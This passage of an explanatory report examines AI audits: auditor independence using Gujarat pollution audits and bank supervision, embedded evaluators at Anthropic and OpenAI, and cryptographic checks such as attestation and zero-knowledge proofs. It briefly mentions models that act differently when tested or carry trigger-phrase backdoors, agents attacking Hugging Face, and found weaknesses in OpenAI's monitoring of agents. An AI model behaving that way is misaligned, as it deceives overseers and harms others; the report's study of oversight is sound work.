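People often expect more from an audit than the auditor promised. Brundage and colleagues note that the public tends to think a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, though auditors claim less. The same could happen with AI. Suppose the assistant's maker fixes the problem with pounds, and a new auditor confirms that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If the true rate is one in 2,000 and doctors ask 50,000 questions a day, the assistant still suggests about 25 dangerous doses a day. The auditor's finding is correct, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many of those doses reach patients.

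Test results also may not carry over to real use. An auditor's questions are usually complete and clearly written, while a tired doctor may leave out the patient's kidney disease. Doctors may also check the assistant's answers less carefully once they hear it has passed an audit, which would let more of its errors reach patients even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

Systems and their surroundings also change after testing. An expiry condition helps only if someone notices that it applies, and the company is usually the first to know. But some changes happen outside the company. For example, if regulators approve a new drug that interacts badly with an old one, the assistant could endanger people by repeating the answer it gave during the audit.

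Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Some weaknesses are found only after release, when far more people look for them. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may also be found only after release.

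## Can the checkers be independent of the companies they check?

An auditor with enough time, skill and access may still tell a company what it wants to hear, because the company chose the auditor, pays for the audit and can hire someone else next year. Much of the world's auditing is arranged this way. The best evidence of how much harm this arrangement does comes from western India, where economists changed it for about half of a group of factories and left it unchanged for the rest.

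### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a reformed system:

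| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Whether anyone repeated the measurements | Only near the end, without warning the auditors | Yes, for a random 20% of readings, in unannounced visits |
| Whether accuracy affected pay | No | In the second year, when pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

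Staff from engineering colleges carried out the repeat measurements, or back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.

Under the usual system, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants typically paid less for an audit than it cost to do one properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

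The back-checks confirmed this suspicion. Under the usual system, auditors reported illegal levels of dust in 7% of readings, while the back-checks found them in 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The reformed system made this kind of false report about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. It was also incomplete, since suspiciously many dust readings still fell just below the limit.

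Plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. Duflo and colleagues link the cuts at the dirtiest plants to the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits probably led plants to pollute less because the regulator was ready to act on the results.

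The experiment tested all the changes as one package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests linking the two helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, back-checks would be a weak deterrent, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. The results also may not fully apply to AI, where an auditor's conclusion is often a judgement that nobody can check by taking a second reading.

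Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. When an Andersen specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

Congress thought the danger serious enough to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, although one scandal cannot prove that the fees caused the bad audits. Duflo and colleagues note that the act put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to their audit clients. It did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of that. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation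 alone would have achieved little, since auditors there had to leave a plant after three years and still misreported.

### What a biased auditor's approval is worth

In the earlier example, 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones passed a test, so a pass raised the probability of safety from 80% to 95%. Suppose now that half of all auditors pass every system they see, the other half apply the test honestly, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. The chance of a pass is then:

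- for a safe system, half of 100% plus half of 95%, or 97.5%
- for an unsafe system, half of 100% plus half of 20%, or 60%

The likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.6 (97.5/60), so a pass raises the probability of safety from 80% to only 87%. A failure still lowers it from 80% to 20%, because only an honest auditor ever fails a company.

This calculation assumes that companies pick their auditors at random. If 80% of the companies with unsafe systems find a lenient auditor, while companies with safe systems still pick at random, 84% of unsafe systems will pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1.16, and a pass raises the probability of safety only to 82%, so letting companies choose their auditors removes most of the evidential value a pass still had.

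The Gujarat data allow a rough version of the same calculation with real figures. Under the usual system, back-checks found that 56% of readings were within the legal limits, but auditors reported that about 85% were. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limits, they must have passed about 65% of those that were over, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Under the reformed system, they passed only about 14% of the readings that were over the limits, and the ratio was about 7. A report that a pollutant was within the limit would have been correct about 66% of the time under the usual system and about 92% under the reformed one.

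A checker can show that it is not lenient by publishing a finding that the company it checks dislikes. METR did this in May 2026 when it criticised Anthropic's survey of its own staff. It published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix showing what it had changed. But a strict checker may later become more cautious once it has more to lose.

### How a company can influence its checker

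Money is the most obvious way for a company to influence its checkers, and some AI evaluators have partly removed that influence. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is enough for it to risk annoying a company.

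A nonprofit that exists to study unreleased AI models depends on the companies for access, however it is funded. If they shut it out, it has nothing to study, and evaluators understand this without being threatened. METR's early work depended on goodwill. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the organisation described its first pre-release tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

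Companies can also control what a checker publishes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, which helps readers discount the findings accordingly. A published pass from a strict checker can still be good evidence when the company has a veto, provided readers know how many reviews took place. But the veto may hide failures, which are the results people most need to see.

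Social ties are harder to measure. Few people have the skills to evaluate advanced AI, and many of them have worked together. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Critics worry that evaluators will go easy on friends and former colleagues, though the same ties may help them get candid answers. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But the reform also sent those auditors to plants that had not been their paying clients, so it may have weakened their social ties too.

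An evaluator may also hope to work for the company later. AI companies pay far more than nonprofits, and a reputation for being difficult could keep an evaluator from being hired. Enron's chief accounting officer, for example, had previously worked at Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron.

Who chooses the checker may matter most, as the calculation above suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts have called this a concern, according to CNA.

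### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to its internal systems and staff, but belongs to an outside organisation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

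Six days later a coalition of testing organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets out five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
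2. **Differing viewpoints.** Each company admits several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
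4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions are safe from retaliatory lawsuits and can count on keeping their funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and others. They can also talk to staff one to one.

Several signatories work for the evaluators METR or Transluce, so they were partly negotiating their own working conditions. The conditions are still sensible, and each blocks at least one of the routes described above.

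The letter does not say who should choose the evaluators, and it forbids only payment that depends on the result. An AI company could therefore meet all five of the Forum's conditions and still pick the friendliest of the qualified candidates. Inviting several organisations makes this harder. In Gujarat, the researchers did not let the plants choose or pay their auditors. The random assignment used there would be difficult to copy because only a handful of organisations can do this work on advanced AI, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

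### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

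Only METR received these terms. CNA describes three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started here.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute.
- The top tier adds access close to an employee's.

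NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says METR promised that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement may matter as much as the laptops, because outsiders can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

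Anthropic initially wanted different terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each agreement has its own subject and terms, which thezvi quotes at length.

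Apollo Research is to send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Apollo divides the assessment into four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. It will publish two reports.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR study, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depended on agreement on its scope.

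Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations hope to follow the assessment with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. This work is useful, but it is closer to helping the company than to checking it.

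Apollo can publish what it learns in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was down for a weekend while a model was training, for example, Apollo might establish this from the system's logs. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some say over the evidence it is least able to tidy up beforehand. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

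Set against the Forum's conditions, the two companies' terms compare as follows:

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Largely met: METR takes no fee and Anthropic has no veto | Mixed: Goodfire serves mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| Differing viewpoints | Partly met: only METR has the fullest access | Partly met: there are four organisations, but they mostly study different things |
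| Transparency | Largely met: METR can publish without permission and dispute redactions | Partly met: Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models, and Apollo needs confirmation of what staff say |
| Protection from retaliation | No announced guarantee | No announced guarantee |
| Access | Nearly met: the main gap is model architecture | Not met: OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment in advance |

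The exclusion of model architecture could be important. Developers often monitor AI agents by reading the reasoning the agents write out as they work, and some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. An evaluator who is not allowed to examine the architecture could struggle to tell how much of the reasoning is visible.

Redactions could also matter more than the word "narrow" suggests, as they did in METR's November study of Anthropic's pace of research. Faculty, another firm in talks to evaluate Anthropic's models, belongs to Accenture, a consultancy that partners with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude. This partnership looks like the kind of commercial tie the Forum's first condition rules out.

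### Critics and replies

Mother Jones contrasts Altman's commitment to "employee-like access" with OpenAI's agreements, which in many cases let the company approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. thezvi adds that the assessors have no access to Slack, where employees message each other, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore do excellent work on one training run while the company broke its own rules elsewhere.

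Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating when Altman had already promised so much, and nobody had a good answer.

The companies' best reply is that they need to protect trade secrets. Facts about how a company trains its models can be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the risk, so no redaction rule will satisfy everyone. Under both companies' terms, the company decides which matters more in each case, and the evaluator's only remedy is to complain in public.

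Security is also a fair concern, since each person with access gives thieves another way in. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. This risk supports screening evaluators and having them work on company equipment, as Anthropic does, but it is a weaker argument for letting the company choose whom they interview.

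OpenAI also says, correctly, that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized". But the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and already had a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which some evaluators had begun to use. Anthropic had shown in October that a company could offer much more. The lack of a standard better explains why terms differ between companies than why OpenAI's terms fell short of its own promise.

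OpenAI signed these agreements voluntarily and called them a first phase. Limited access can still produce results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. Narrow assessments like this are good evidence about what they cover, but not about the company as a whole.

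Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a different objection to Anthropic's arrangement. Quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Reviewers with employee-level access have as much material to read as an employee does, and whatever they don't have time for goes unreviewed. This is a good reason to treat METR's reports as covering only what its staff reached, and to send more people.

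### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it neither said what he had done wrong nor put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside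 safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang wrote that remaining employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a different account. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. When the researchers published a letter asking the company to keep working with outside evaluators, OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

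Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish evidence about former staff, so OpenAI's silence on the details is only weak evidence against the company. The accounts may also partly describe the same conduct, which Korbak could see as doing his job and OpenAI could see as breaking its rules. METR's investigators needed someone at OpenAI to tell them things the company considered sensitive.

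The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who does not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot know what is safe to tell an evaluator, and the cautious choice is to say little. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. Balesni had also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, according to KJZZ, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI signed up in November.

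### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful partly because embedded supervision has a mixed record.

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim reported that examiners were too deferential to the banks. One interviewee had noticed this within three weeks of starting the job. Economists call this problem regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it is supposed to control.

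Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said the Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy, and the Fed denied this. Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, so the public eventually learned far more about how examiners dealt with the bank than it knows about the dispute at OpenAI.

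These accounts show that capture can happen but not how common it is. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, offers better evidence about what makes supervisors lenient. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources.

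Most of these banks were too small to have resident examiners, but the finding is relevant to AI because it shows that a checker can be lenient without being corrupt. An evaluator who thinks one AI company is more careful than its rivals might hesitate to publish something that would help those rivals. Rules about payment and job offers would not prevent that, but adding a second evaluator with different sympathies might.

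Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. They work for a government that can demand records and punish a bank, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. US law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the job, from working for a bank they supervised. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside assessments under the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

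METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, whose reports are normally confidential. It can publish its findings, and if Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could say so publicly. That would embarrass the company, but it would not restore the access or reveal what METR would have found.

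## Can a claim be verified without trusting the checker?

Outsiders still have to trust METR's account of what it saw inside Anthropic. Some methods from computer security reduce this dependence, because anyone can check the result without trusting the person who supplied it. They can establish a few narrow claims about an AI system, for example, that the model answering a hospital's questions is the one an auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues rely on such tools for their highest level of audit.

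### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a system should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Cryptographers now take this to mean that a cipher's security should depend only on its key, and that designers should assume everything else is public. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, adds more generally that any secret is a possible source of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

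For an AI audit, this means publishing the method and keeping only the test questions secret. Other experts can then look for flaws in the method, and if the questions leak, the auditor can write new ones. The principle is harder to apply to a model's safeguards because many AI filters, unlike a good cipher, are easier to defeat once people know how they work.

### Thompson's compiler

People write programs as source code, and a program called a compiler translates the code into instructions that a machine can run. An auditor who wants to know what a program does would naturally read its source code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how this can fail. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack in three steps:

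1. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the trick.
2. The compiler also translated its own source code. He therefore added another alteration, which recognised that code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler.
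3. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both alterations from the source code. From then on, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves, however closely they read it. He added that an attacker could alter a lower level of the system, such as the instructions built into a processor, where the change would be almost impossible to find.

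*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a defence against the compiler attack. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the final program should be identical to it, bit for bit. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC.

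Passing Wheeler's test means only that the source code accurately describes the program. In 2016, programmers discovered that a Microsoft compiler was quietly inserting usage-tracking code into the programs it built. Wheeler says his test would not typically detect that.

An AI auditor faces a similar problem. The auditor may read the code for a medical assistant's dose filter and find it sound, while the company's servers run different code. The model has no readable source code, because it consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that training produced.

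### A published fingerprint

Suppose an auditor has approved the medical assistant, and a hospital wants to know whether it is getting the same model. The auditor can put the file of parameters through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one parameter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that gives the same string. The auditor publishes the string, and the hospital computes the string for its own copy and compares the two. For a model with eight billion parameters, the computation takes about a minute on an ordinary computer.

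Checking the model's fingerprint is enough for a hospital that runs the model on its own computers, provided the auditor also took fingerprints of the filter and the settings. But many companies keep their models on their own servers, and the hospital sees only the answers. A company could then publish the right fingerprint and still send some questions to a cheaper model.

Researchers have tried to detect such substitutions from the answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that users could rely on against a determined company. The available methods were poor at detecting a compressed version of the same model, and a company could weaken statistical tests by making substitutions at random.

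*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a newer test. It calculates how likely the claimed model would be to write each answer, allows for differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look unusual. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate was at most about 7% on 26 honest services. Repeated tests like this would make cheating risky, but they require a copy of the claimed model. If only the auditor has one, the hospital has to trust the auditor again.

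### A signed statement from a chip

Some processors can run software in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a secret key. This is called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to connect an audit to the answers that users later receive:

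1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up and the chip signs a measurement of its software. The company and the auditor check the signature.
3. The company encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read them. Neither side sees the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model, code and questions.
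5. When a hospital asks a question, a new enclave compares its model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature that links it to the question, the model and the score.

If the enclave works as intended, the company cannot swap the model and the auditor cannot invent a score.

The first version was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's servers. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the uncompressed model's $0.12. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but that matches a run on an ordinary processor without an enclave.

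Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown, because some graphics chips now have their own protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 leaves its memory and the links between chips unprotected in this mode, but that the next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested that generation on models including one with 229 billion parameters. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%, and some standard set-ups by 30% to 40%. Training slowed by 10% to 13%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection is secure.

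A hospital that relies on attestation has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which in Schnabl's prototype was Amazon, the owner of the servers. Researchers have also found several ways to break into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on different makers' hardware, so that people can choose which signature to believe. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, but the model or the test questions could leak if any one enclave fails.

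The hospital also has to trust the software inside the enclave. A chip would give Thompson's compromised login program a valid signature, because the signature identifies a program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Outsiders therefore need the source code and a way to rebuild the program from it and compare fingerprints.

### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers it used. The company first publishes a commitment to its model's parameters, which hides them but prevents the company from changing them later. It then expresses the model's calculation as equations. For example, a model may need the larger of two numbers, a and b. The company can prove that c is the right answer by showing that (c − a)(c − b) = 0, which means c equals one of them, and that neither c − a nor c − b is negative.

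A large model runs through too many steps for a hospital to check each one. The proof combines them into polynomials, which are expressions like 3x² + 2x + 1, and the checker tests these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most. If the checker picks a point at random from 10³⁰ possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a one in 10²⁴ chance of passing.

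To show that the hospital is getting the audited model, the company would attach to each answer a proof that the committed parameters produced it from the hospital's question. The hospital would then check that the commitment matches the one in the audit report. *NanoZK* (2026) includes this step, but it works with models about the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

#### From image classifiers to language models

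*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that can also prove facts about training. The company commits to its training data and parameters, then proves that training on the data produced the parameters. An outsider can ask for a calculation on either, such as a check for training images that closely resemble a copyrighted one, and the company returns the answer with a proof.

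Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested small image classifiers and a film recommender. For one classifier, proving a single training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. They estimated that a copyright audit of 1,020 flower photographs would cost $108 and that checking whether the recommender was suppressing a film would cost about $10. The method reveals the model's general design, but not its parameters, and does not detect whether someone tampered with the data beforehand.

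In principle, Anthropic could use a similar proof to show that a figure such as its 1.97-fold acceleration follows from records it keeps secret. Outsiders would still have to trust that the records were accurate.

Proofs for language models take much longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that another system, zkPyTorch, takes 150 seconds per token with an eight-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours to prove. Adding processors helps only up to a point, since *zkComposer* (2026) found that one such system stopped getting faster beyond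 16 parallel threads.

A hospital could reduce the time needed by asking for proofs of only some answers. Suppose the company signs every answer when it sends it, and the hospital later picks 300 at random. If a different model wrote 1% of all answers, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 388 seconds each, the 300 proofs would take about 32 hours, which might be acceptable once a month.

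Slow proofs are better suited to audits, because the company has to prove each test result only once. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its model's parameters before the auditor reveals the test questions, so it cannot train the model on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that last rate, 1,000 test passages would take about a day and a half, although these times leave out part of the work of a complete proof.

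#### Where trust remains

Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on a chip maker's honesty, but a mistake in the software that turns the model into equations could let a false claim pass. Some proof systems also need a set of starting numbers that nobody knows how to exploit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used a set that more than 75 participants helped generate, which is secure if at least one of them was honest.

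The audited model may also only approximate the one people use. Liang and colleagues prove results for a rounded copy of the parameters, because proving exact decimal arithmetic takes a lot of computation. Schnabl's enclave could hold only a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original on a graphics chip. An auditor would need evidence that such differences do not affect safety.

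| Method | Recent performance | What a hospital still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | About a minute for eight billion parameters | That the company runs the model it published the fingerprint of, unless the hospital runs it itself |
| Hardware attestation | 1% to 3% slower in well-configured systems, including one with 229 billion parameters | The chip maker, the chip's defences and the software in the enclave |
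| Zero-knowledge proof | 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters | The proof software, its mathematical assumptions and the match between the rounded model and the original |

With all three methods, the hospital also has to trust whoever chose the test.

### Why a proven pass does not prove safety

Suppose the maker of the medical assistant had proved that the audited model wrote all 5,000 test answers, and that hospitals were using the same model. The assistant would still have suggested dangerous doses when doctors gave weights in pounds, which the test never included. Cryptography also could not have shown that the graders were right to call the answers safe, because a pharmacist's judgement is not a calculation that a computer can repeat. The company could use a second AI model as the grader and prove what score it gave, but someone would then have to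 check whether its scores were right.

Liang and colleagues protect against a dishonest company but assume that the auditor follows the procedure. An auditor as lenient as those in Gujarat could choose easy questions, set a low pass mark, or secretly send the company the questions before it commits to a model. The proof would still be valid in each case. Cheating would be harder if several organisations supplied sealed sets of questions and someone drew from them at random after the company had committed to a model.

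The same model can also behave differently in a test and in use. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory, so a matching fingerprint would not have exposed the fraud. A model that recognises tests, or that someone has trained to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, also has the same parameters however it behaves, so its fingerprint would match too.

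Finally, a chip can certify a test result, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing. In one of Schnabl's tests, for example, the model in the enclave gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, and someone would have to judge whether that is low enough.

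## What do laws and agreements require beyond a company's word?

Cryptography can prove which model an auditor tested, but the company must first allow the audit. Legislators can require companies to allow audits, though few have. Most AI safety laws only require a company to publish a policy or assess itself. The table orders the main rules by how much they require beyond the company's own declaration. Three of the state laws listed, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, cover "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These three laws put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

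| What the rule adds | Rule and who it covers | Who picks the checker | What becomes public | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published policy | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act; large frontier developers | No checker required | Safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeats | January 2026; January 2027 |
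| Self-assessment | EU AI Act; makers of most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | The maker checks itself | An entry in an EU database | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | December 2027 |
| Outside review, with exceptions | EU Code of Practice; developers of the most capable models that sign it | The developer | A summary, if needed to manage the risk | None under the code itself | August 2025 |
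| Optional audit | California's SB 813 and AB 1405; any AI company that wants an audit | The company | The auditor's methods and funding | None for companies; auditors can lose their registration | 2027 to 2029 |
| Mandatory audit | Illinois's SB 315; large frontier developers | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
| Mandatory audit | New York City's Local Law 144; employers using automated hiring tools | The employer or the tool's vendor | A summary of the results | $500, then $1,500, for each day of use | July 2023 |
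| State inspection | EU AI Act; developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission | No fixed duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

### A published policy

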